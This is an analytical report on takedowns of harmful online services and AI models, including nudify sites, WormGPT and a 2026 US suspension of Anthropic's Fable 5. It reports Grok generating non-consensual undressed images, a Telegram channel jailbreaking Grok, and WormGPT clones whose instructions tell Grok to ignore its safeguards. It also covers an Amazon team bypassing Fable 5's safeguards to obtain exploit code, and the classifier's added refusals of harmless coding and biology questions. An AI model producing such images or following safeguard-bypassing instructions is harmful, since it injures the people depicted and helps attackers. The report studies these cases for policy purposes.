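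### Hosting, logins, payments and advertising

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind these images into 11 categories, from training data and models to search engines and payment processors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers just one, the platforms where people share the images. Of the 63 state laws the researchers read, most targeted individuals and only five explicitly applied to technology companies. In May 2026 Minnesota went further by barring anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an image with it.

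The companies that supply internet services to deepfake sites could act without a new law, and a few of them supply a large share of the trade. In a study of these suppliers published in September 2026, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses and found 88 sites hosting AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Cole (2026) reports in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton Mail were the dominant suppliers.

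Of the 88 sites, 38 were dedicated to such images. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports the study's finding that Cloudflare accounted for 33 of the 43 hosting services identified for those 38 sites. Google had issued the security certificates, which enable encrypted connections, for 31 of them. The hosting total exceeds 38 because some sites used more than one service. The count of 33 may overstate Cloudflare's role as a host. Cloudflare often relays traffic between visitors and a customer's server to speed up delivery and block attacks, so a lookup can show Cloudflare's name and miss the company that stores the files.

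Nudify sites depend on many of the same firms. ISD found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare and 28 used Vercel, another hosting company. In Mantzarlis's sample of 85 sites, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare services, and 53 let users log in with a Google account.

ISD thinks a few decisions by suppliers could disrupt a large part of the trade, but it also notes that these sites use standard modern software that operators can quickly move to another supplier. Several suppliers would probably have to cut the sites off at once and keep them cut off for some time. MrDeepFakes is the only clear case here of a site that closed when a supplier left, and it had apparently lost its data as well.

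The suppliers don't all have the same power to act. WordPress told Cole that its software is open source, that anyone can install it, and that WordPress.org neither hosts these sites nor controls what they publish. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a related business, does host websites. Like the developer of an open-weight model, the makers of WordPress cannot take back installed copies, but a host can cut off a customer's site. Google said it could not investigate without the sites' addresses, and Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not reply.

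Nudify sites can still offer logins when only some login providers cut them off. In 2024 WIRED found Google's login system on 16 nudify sites. Apple and Discord ended the accounts of developers connected to sites that WIRED had examined. But more than a year later, Indicator found that users could still log in with Google on six of the ten leading sites it checked.

Payment companies have more influence over businesses that want to look respectable. Their pressure made Civitai ban models of real people, but nudify operators have found ways round it. ISD found sites whose "pay by card" button leads to a cryptocurrency service, which makes it harder for card companies to recognise the seller. Another site recruits people to accept customers' money through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These arrangements probably lose the sites some customers,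 but ISD did not measure how many.

Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms during 2025, despite Meta's promise to act against them. Removing the advertisements would not immediately stop people from visiting the sites. More than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's study came from people who went straight to the address, and another quarter came from search engines. Display advertising accounted for 2.7% of visits and social media for 3.6%. These figures probably understate the effect of advertising, because someone who discovers a site through an advertisement may type in the address next time.

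The app stores have had more visible success. Early in 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress women in photographs. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though people use some of them for other purposes. Both companies removed dozens. ISD could still find nudify apps easily in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer found them. Apple and Google control what appears in their stores, so they can keep checking for replacements. Nobody seems to have measured how many users then switched to websites.

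### The domain seizures of 2026

In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of CFake and SOCFake, two sites for sexual deepfakes of famous women. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). French investigators estimated that CFake held about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people and received 4 million views a month.

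Visitors to the two seized domains now see a police notice, but the files may still be on a server, and an operator who has them can try again at another address. French police also arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of helping to run CFake, and he was due to stand trial in Paris on 7 July. They found about $64,000 in cryptocurrency at his home. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) describes the money as the site's advertising revenue. An arrest probably makes a site less likely to return than a seizure alone would, at least if the suspect was essential to running it.

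On 14 September the Manhattan District Attorney seized another 12 domains. The sites sold deepfake videos of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The district attorney would not say whether arrests would follow, but said his office would watch for the sites and try to take down any that reappeared at new addresses (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026).

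There seem to be no public reports that any of these 14 sites has come back, but that is weak evidence that none has. The Manhattan seizures are less than three months old, and the office did not release the sites' names, so most outsiders would not recognise a revived one.

The seizures helped some of the people in the images. In July 2026 Shultz searched 160 sites known for deepfakes and similar material for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. Eight of the Manhattan seizures ended the exposure of 19 of those politicians. This helps even if somebody later rebuilds the sites, because fewer people see the pictures while the sites are offline.

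A seized site can still appear in search results after it goes offline. Shultz checked a large deepfake domain that had been seized earlier and found that Google searches still returned 47 records from it more than a month after the seizure. These results no longer lead to the images, but they can still link a person's name to deepfake pornography. Shultz also found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes, and attributes this to poor enforcement. Most of the sites are available from any country, so a national law might make little difference to measured exposure even where the police enforce it well.

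### Grok's image editing

The best-known restriction of 2026 involved Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could have Grok edit photographs by tagging it in a reply. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in other users' pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour.

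On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image editing on X to paying subscribers. The restriction covered only one route to the model, and journalists quickly found that people who did not pay could still edit images through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X. On 14 January xAI added safeguards against edits that undress people.

ISD counted more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most came between the end of December and 11 January. The count fell to just over 33,000 in February and about 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped complying. The fall is hard to attribute to the safeguards alone, because requests peaked before the safeguards of 14 January, at the height of the news coverage, and some people may have lost interest or moved to other tools.

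ISD monitored public posts and did not test Grok itself. Reuters reporters tested it in the second half of January, using photographs of themselves and their colleagues. They told Grok that the people pictured had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images in most attempts. They also noted that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before. The two sets of findings are compatible if the new limits worked better on public replies than in private conversations with the chatbot.

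xAI had the same control over Grok as OpenAI had over GPT-4o, but it faced users who were working against the fix. Thousands of them had joined a Telegram channel devoted to jailbreaking Grok, meaning that they looked for prompts that would get past its safeguards. Changing the model also did nothing about the images it had already made, and some from December were still on X in late March.

### WormGPT

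WormGPT was a chatbot that its developer advertised on a hacking forum in 2023 as a version of ChatGPT without the restrictions. Buyers could ask it to write malware or convincing emails that would trick a company into sending money. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight language model from 2021. The security company SlashNext publicised it that July, and the journalist Brian Krebs identified its developer in early August. The developer shut WormGPT down within days and blamed the publicity.

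Other people kept using the name WormGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots with that name, which different sellers had advertised on the criminal forum BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025. The researchers got both chatbots to output their hidden instructions and concluded that both used existing models. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the other sent users' requests to Grok with instructions telling Grok to ignore its safeguards.

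The brand had returned, but with different models and apparently different owners. Buyers may not have lost much when the original closed, since its developer said in his farewell message that people could do as well by jailbreaking ChatGPT. xAI could stop one of the two later versions by closing the account that connects it to Grok or by improving the safeguards that its instructions bypass. Mistral AI has no such control over the copy of Mixtral behind the other.

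## When have shutdowns of other online services lasted?

Nobody has published weekly figures for MrDeepFakes that might show where its users went. Researchers have much better data on some services unrelated to AI, including drug markets, film piracy sites and websites that sell cyberattacks. The effects of most takedowns they studied faded within weeks or months, but some lasted longer.

Whether a takedown worked depends partly on what is measured. A site can stay closed while its users carry on elsewhere and total activity recovers. Harm can also fall less than activity, for example if the people who quit were doing little damage. Many studies measure the site or the activity but have no data on harm.

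### Sites that closed while the trade continued

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, from a few dollars a month. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 23 never came back and the other 25 returned at new addresses, after a median of 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned.

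The booters that returned after the first wave had 80–90% less traffic than before, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks. The researchers had four sources for this. Two were networks of honeypots, which are computers that pose as easy ones to exploit and record what attackers do. The others were alerts from customers of the security company Netscout and the attack counts that booters publish to impress buyers. For each source, the researchers fitted two years of weekly counts to a model that, in simplified form, is

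$$\log E[Y_t]=\text{trend}_t+\text{season}_t+\beta D_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the number of attacks in week $t$, and $D_t$ is 1 in the weeks when the seizures might have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The seizures then changed attacks by a factor of $e^{\beta}$, compared with what the trend and the time of year would predict. The last column below converts the study's values of β into percentages.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Fall in the raw count | Fall allowing for trend and season |
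|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% |

All four falls are statistically significant, but the seizures may not fully explain them. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources also show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave of seizures had no clear effect on attacks in any source. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new, smaller ones made up the lost volume.

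The online drug trade recovered from a harsher shutdown. Silk Road was a market where customers paid in Bitcoin. It ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. In October 2013 police shut it down, arrested its operator and confiscated the money it was holding for buyers and sellers. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, estimated sales on 16 such markets from buyers' reviews, which most of the big markets required. Silk Road's sales were about $300,000 a day in early 2013. By late January 2014, less than four months after it closed, combined daily sales on the remaining markets were far higher.

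Former Silk Road administrators and sellers had opened Silk Road 2.0 by early November 2013. Police closed that site and several smaller ones a year later, but within weeks total sales had recovered to more than half their previous level. The data become too patchy in February 2015 to show whether sales recovered fully.

Online sex advertising in the United States also largely recovered after shutdowns. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Craigslist removed its personal ads two days later, and in April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) found that total ads and visits were close to their old levels within six months.

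To test whether the shutdowns had caused the growth on other sites, they compared 153 cities that had relied on Craigslist and Backpage to different degrees. Their model is

$$y_{it}=\beta_0+\beta\,(\text{Intensity}_i\times\text{After}_t)+\mu_i+\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of ads on other sites in city $i$ and month $t$, and $\text{Intensity}_i$ is the number of ads a month the city used to have on the two closed sites, both per 100,000 residents. $\text{After}_t$ is 1 after the sites closed. The terms $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_t$ account for lasting differences between cities and changes that affected every city, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. β is the number of ads gained elsewhere for each ad lost. It averaged 0.4 over the months after the shutdowns and reached 0.73 by the seventh month in a month-by-month version of the model. More than three-quarters of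 the gain went to offshore sites, where the American law was hard to enforce.

### A forum that came back at half its size

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members single people out for harassment, and some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, which led to an armed raid on her home. She started a campaign for internet companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which had protected it from DDoS attacks, dropped it on 3 September. Other suppliers followed, including some of the world's largest network operators. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

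*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compares the forum's posts and traffic before and after Cloudflare's decision, up to the end of 2022. Both fell by about half. The core members, 9% of users, had written 80% of the posts. Half of them stayed, while roughly 87% of casual users left. Discussion moved to Telegram while the forum was down and moved back when it reopened. The main rival forum did not grow, so total activity probably fell, at least for a few months. The study has no control group, but few other explanations fit such a sudden drop.

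Tweets from the campaign dropped almost to zero within weeks, but the forum's owner kept working on the site. He switched suppliers, set up his own hosting company and built his own protection against attacks. The researchers report that activity on the forum later returned to its old level, though the forum still had outages.

### What happened to the harm?

The number of DDoS attacks is a fairly good measure of the harm they cause, although some attacks do far more damage than others. Kiwi Farms has no comparable measure, because nobody has data on how much harassment its members carried out offline. Halving the number of posts may not have halved the harassment, since the most committed members were the most likely to stay. Newcomers who joined during the disruption also wrote posts that were two to two and a half times as toxic as usual for their first couple of weeks.

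Supporters of FOSTA hoped it would reduce trafficking, while opponents feared it would push sex workers onto the street and expose them to violence. Zeng and colleagues estimated that the law led to 2.5% fewer trafficking cases, 5.7% more prostitution arrests, 1.6% fewer killings of women and 2% more reported rapes, but none of these effects was statistically significant.

Zeng and colleagues describe these null results as precisely estimated, but that seems too strong for two of the four. Judging by the standard errors, trafficking cases could have risen or fallen by about a quarter, and killings of women by about a fifth. An earlier study attributed a 10–17% fall in killings of women to Craigslist's sex ads. The shutdowns could have reversed a fall of that size without the change showing up clearly in this data.

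### Why studies of film piracy disagree

Studies of the harm from film piracy try to measure lost sales. The US government shut down Megaupload, a file-storage and sharing site, in January 2012. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2013) compared countries where the site had been more and less popular and concluded that the shutdown raised major studios' digital film revenue by 6.5–8.5%. The measurement covers only the 18 weeks after the shutdown, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Pulling the Plug on Digital Piracy*, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

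The closure of Kino.to, a German streaming site, in June 2011 had much less effect. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the web browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 in each of three other countries. Kino.to had 79% of the German market, but visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5% overall and by about 27% among its former users. There was little sign that people turned to legal services. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, called the decline short-lived.

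News coverage of the shutdown also drew new visitors to piracy sites. People who had never used Kino.to but clicked on articles about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. Most of the increase came from articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers had no reason to fear prosecution.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) offers a plausible explanation for the difference. Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, so its closure broke links on many other sites, and somebody had to upload the films again. Kino.to held only links, so a new site could point to the same films. Fear may also have contributed, since Aguiar and colleagues note that two of Megaupload's competitors restricted file sharing within days of its closure. They also cite evidence that box-office takings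 for films on narrow release fell after Megaupload closed, perhaps because piracy had publicized them.

Danaher and colleagues then tested whether blocking many sites at once could work even if every film stayed online. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. In each case, the researchers tested whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits more than light users and non-users did.

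After the 2012 block, users went to other piracy sites or used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a visitor appear to be in another country. The blocks of 2013 and 2014 reduced piracy, and the users they affected increased their visits to paid legal services by 7–12%. With more sites blocked, people were less likely to know an unblocked site they trusted. The difference between these results is probably the best evidence in any of these cases that the number of targets matters. It isn't conclusive, because legal streaming may also have become more attractive between 2012 and 2014.

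### What made some effects last longer

The booter seizures suggest that taking down many domains isn't enough to make a shutdown last. Police seized 62 domains in the two waves of 2022 and 2023, compared with 15 in December 2018, and attacks recovered in about six weeks both times. One difference from the British blocks is that people who pirate films can pay for a legal subscription instead, while booter customers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game have no legal alternative.

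Repeating the seizures might make them more effective, but the evidence so far is mixed. The nine booters that police seized twice got better at recovering. After the second seizure, they needed a median of one hour from registering a new domain to getting back online. Vu and colleagues think the first wave may have removed the less committed operators, or that it would take more waves to wear down the rest. Police went on to seize 27 booters in December 2024, and in April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported the seizure of 53 more domains.

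*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), by Cambridge researchers involved in the booter study, argues that even without closing the market, turning booters from easy tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would be a win. Continuous pressure on buyers has had some success. From December 2017 to June 2018 the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search ads warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while they kept rising elsewhere, but the effect disappeared soon after the ads stopped.

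Arresting an operator can end a site, as it did with Silk Road, but other people can take over the trade. Arresting sellers may do more. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which action against a number of online drug sellers, without closing the markets, reduced sales and did not increase them on other sites. Kiwi Farms, by contrast, lost suppliers, but the person who kept the forum running stayed free. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that cutting off suppliers is unlikely to be very effective unless someone can arrest, legally restrain or deter the key maintainers.

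The effects of arrests and seizures are hard to separate when both happen together. Police arrested seven people around the time of the first wave of booter seizures, which may have helped persuade the operators of some of the 23 booters that did not return to quit. The day after the seizures, one operator wrote that the income was risky and that more police action was coming.

How easily users can switch to a replacement also matters. The sites that replaced Backpage were easy to find in search results and looked much the same. One operator had registered a spare domain six months before the 2018 booter operation. Kopp and colleagues report in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) that the new site was among the world's million most visited within three days, and that accounts from the old one still worked. After the 2022 seizures, many operators had erased their records and customers had to register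 again, which may be one reason the returning sites had so few visitors.

Drug buyers also need to trust the market, since it holds their money until the goods arrive, and they rely on sellers' ratings. Soska and Christin found that a large theft from Silk Road 2.0 in early 2014 led to a rapid fall in its sales that lasted until April, while its competitors were unaffected. After both thefts and police raids, cannabis made up a larger share of sales across the markets for two to three months, perhaps because the penalties are lighter. The National Crime Agency tried to create distrust by setting up fake booters that warned people who registered. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, mostly in a brief burst after the first seizures.

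### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug markets need buyers and sellers, and forums need members. A takedown scatters these people, and even if the site returns, they have to find one another again. Someone who has downloaded an AI model can use it alone, and loses no ratings, contacts or account when the site it came from closes. The 80–90% loss of traffic at the revived booters is therefore not evidence about people who already have a model's files.

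Pirated films are a closer match to AI models, because one person can use either alone. But replacing Megaupload meant finding and uploading a vast number of files, whereas restoring a deleted model takes only one surviving copy. Deleting an open-weight model would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the large one that closing Megaupload had.

Nudify sites and criminal chatbots have more in common with booters, since customers must find a working site and pay its operator. But these customers are buying from software and don't need a trusted seller, so switching may be easier for them than it was for drug buyers.

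The comparison with booters may be too pessimistic for a leading hosted model. A booter operator can reopen in hours with a cheap domain and some rented servers, but few companies can train a frontier model. If the provider holds the only copy of the weights, nobody else can restore that model, although a rival may already offer one that is nearly as good.

How much a removal helps also depends on the kind of harm. The Kiwi Farms campaign drove away most casual users but only half of the core users. A similar result for an AI capability would prevent a lot of harm if many casual users were causing it, as with fake nudes of classmates. It would help much less against a capability that a few determined people could use to cause a disaster.

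## What happened when the US government took a frontier model offline in June 2026?

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two new frontier models, which were among the most capable in existence. Both were hosted models, and nobody else could put them back online.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

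At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company now needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world (News Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed online.

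Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it for a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter that day did not mention any change for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of their "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means something reaching people who are not supposed to have it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, and the model returned to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterwards. The order lasted 18 days and the outage about 19.

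### The government's case

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Officials have explained little of their reasoning in public. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. (Lawyers also dispute whether the export-control power covers access to a hosted model at all.)

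The fullest account on the record comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. At a congressional hearing in July, a member asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

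Unnamed officials made stronger claims to the press. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their claims that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Dawn quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. All of these sources had a side to defend, so it is hard to know how the talks went.

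The officials' worry was reasonable, even if they explained it badly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Since Fable 5 is the same model, only its safeguards keep that ability from the public. Anthropic also expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Officials who heard of a bypass within days of the launch might well have wondered whether it was the first sign of a universal jailbreak.

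### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic replied that this bypass had not unlocked any special capability. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could also reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

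Kimi K2.7 matters most for the question of removal. It is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the US government could not have withdrawn it by writing to an American company. If Anthropic's result is right, people could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout the suspension to do what Amazon's researchers had done.

Anthropic had a strong interest in that result because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted its best product back. It chose the models and ran the tests, and its post gives no prompts, success rates or numbers of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries might count as able to do the job, but it would be less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time.

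Some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had helped negotiate international export controls on hacking software. She read the research, which Anthropic had given her, and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. She was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the order. SC Media reported that they named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models with similar abilities, and called Mythos-class models "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". The signatories use such tools every day, so their opinion deserves some weight. But a letter is weaker evidence than a test, and many of them presumably wanted access back.

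The open letter doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. If the signatories are right that Mythos 5 is not uniquely good, even a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have added little danger. If Anthropic is right that it is uniquely good, Amazon's researchers had reached only a small part of what the model could do, and a better jailbreak might have reached the rest. The replication by weaker models fits both views, because it is good evidence about the reported bypass but not about future ones.

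CAISI's opinion would help settle the matter, but its evaluation does not seem to be public. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

It is also unclear why the order covered only Anthropic. CyberScoop notes that it did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak model, which has similar abilities to find and fix vulnerabilities. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the department what principled distinctions, if any, it was drawing between advanced models.

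The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers something they could not get elsewhere. Officials may still have been right to act on 12 June, because they may have known much less then and might also have had evidence they could not publish.

### What came back

The model that returned on 1 July was the same one, with a new safety classifier. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's output, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless too, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches low-risk behaviour, and Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in that category.

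According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would stop other techniques. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and the company had said in June that other public models could find them without a bypass. Someone the classifier stops may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8.

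Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days, users were complaining that Fable 5 restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that defenders who will never qualify for Mythos 5 lose the most.

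Independent tests show roughly how much the safeguards as a whole affect performance, but they don't isolate the effect of the new classifier. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks. The effect was much larger in fields that the safeguards monitor closely. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 retry them.

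### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a company or government should act. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, in a framework it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
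| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Under the first criterion, a jailbreak is less severe if attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere. Amazon's finding would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. The score would also fall as freely available models improve, even if nobody fixed the jailbreak, because it would give an attacker less of an advantage. This criterion seems sensible for deciding whether to withdraw a single model, but it could hide a general rise in danger, because if every developer compares its model with everyone else's, each may find that its own jailbreaks add little.

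In its June proposal, Anthropic did not say how the four scores would combine or what score would justify taking a model offline. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple a power grid, it promised only to start preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A developer also has a reason to give jailbreaks of its own product low scores, so the scale would be more convincing if someone else did the scoring.

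### Where did the users go?

The easiest substitute for Fable 5 was probably another Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 stayed online, and a customer could switch to it without opening a new account. Figures that compare companies don't count customers who made this switch.

Most claims about users leaving Anthropic rest on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between more than 400 models. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on a personal website, added up the tokens that users sent to each company's models. It concluded that Anthropic had lost ground mainly to GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai.

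| Company | Week before launch (2–8 June) | Week of the order (9–15 June) | Last week of June (23–29 June) | Change since the week of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 points |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 points |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 points |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 points |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 points |
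| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 points |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 points |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 points |
| Total tokens | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | +3 trillion |

The article gets some dates wrong. It puts Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, "exactly one day after" the ban, and Fable 5's return on 3 July. Its weekly table also wrongly shows zeros for GLM, apparently because it counts only GLM-5.2. The article's daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. With both versions included, GLM's share still rose substantially, from about 1.3% in the week of the order to about 7.2% two weeks later.

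Anthropic's fall looks smaller in tokens than in share of traffic. Its weekly traffic dropped 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, and was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. GLM-5.2 was handling about 2.1 trillion tokens a week by then, so most of its traffic can't have come from Anthropic's loss of 0.3 trillion. Perhaps Anthropic would have grown if the government had not intervened. If it had kept its launch-week share of 20.7%, it would have had about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week of June, about half of what GLM-5.2 gained.

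The daily figures give even less support to the idea that the order sent people to GLM. In the three days after Fable 5 went offline, a weekend and a Monday, GLM's traffic was below its usual level. It jumped on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 first appeared in the OpenRouter data. Z.ai had begun rolling the model out on 13 June, the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. A good new model at a low price would probably have attracted many developers even without the order.

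The order may still have helped Chinese models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported at the time that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that no government could suddenly take away. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* attributes part of the growth in Chinese models to the order. Their traffic on OpenRouter more than doubled between the end of May and the last week of June. But the article's main example is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive said cheaper models and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Gordon gives the price of a million tokens of output as $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

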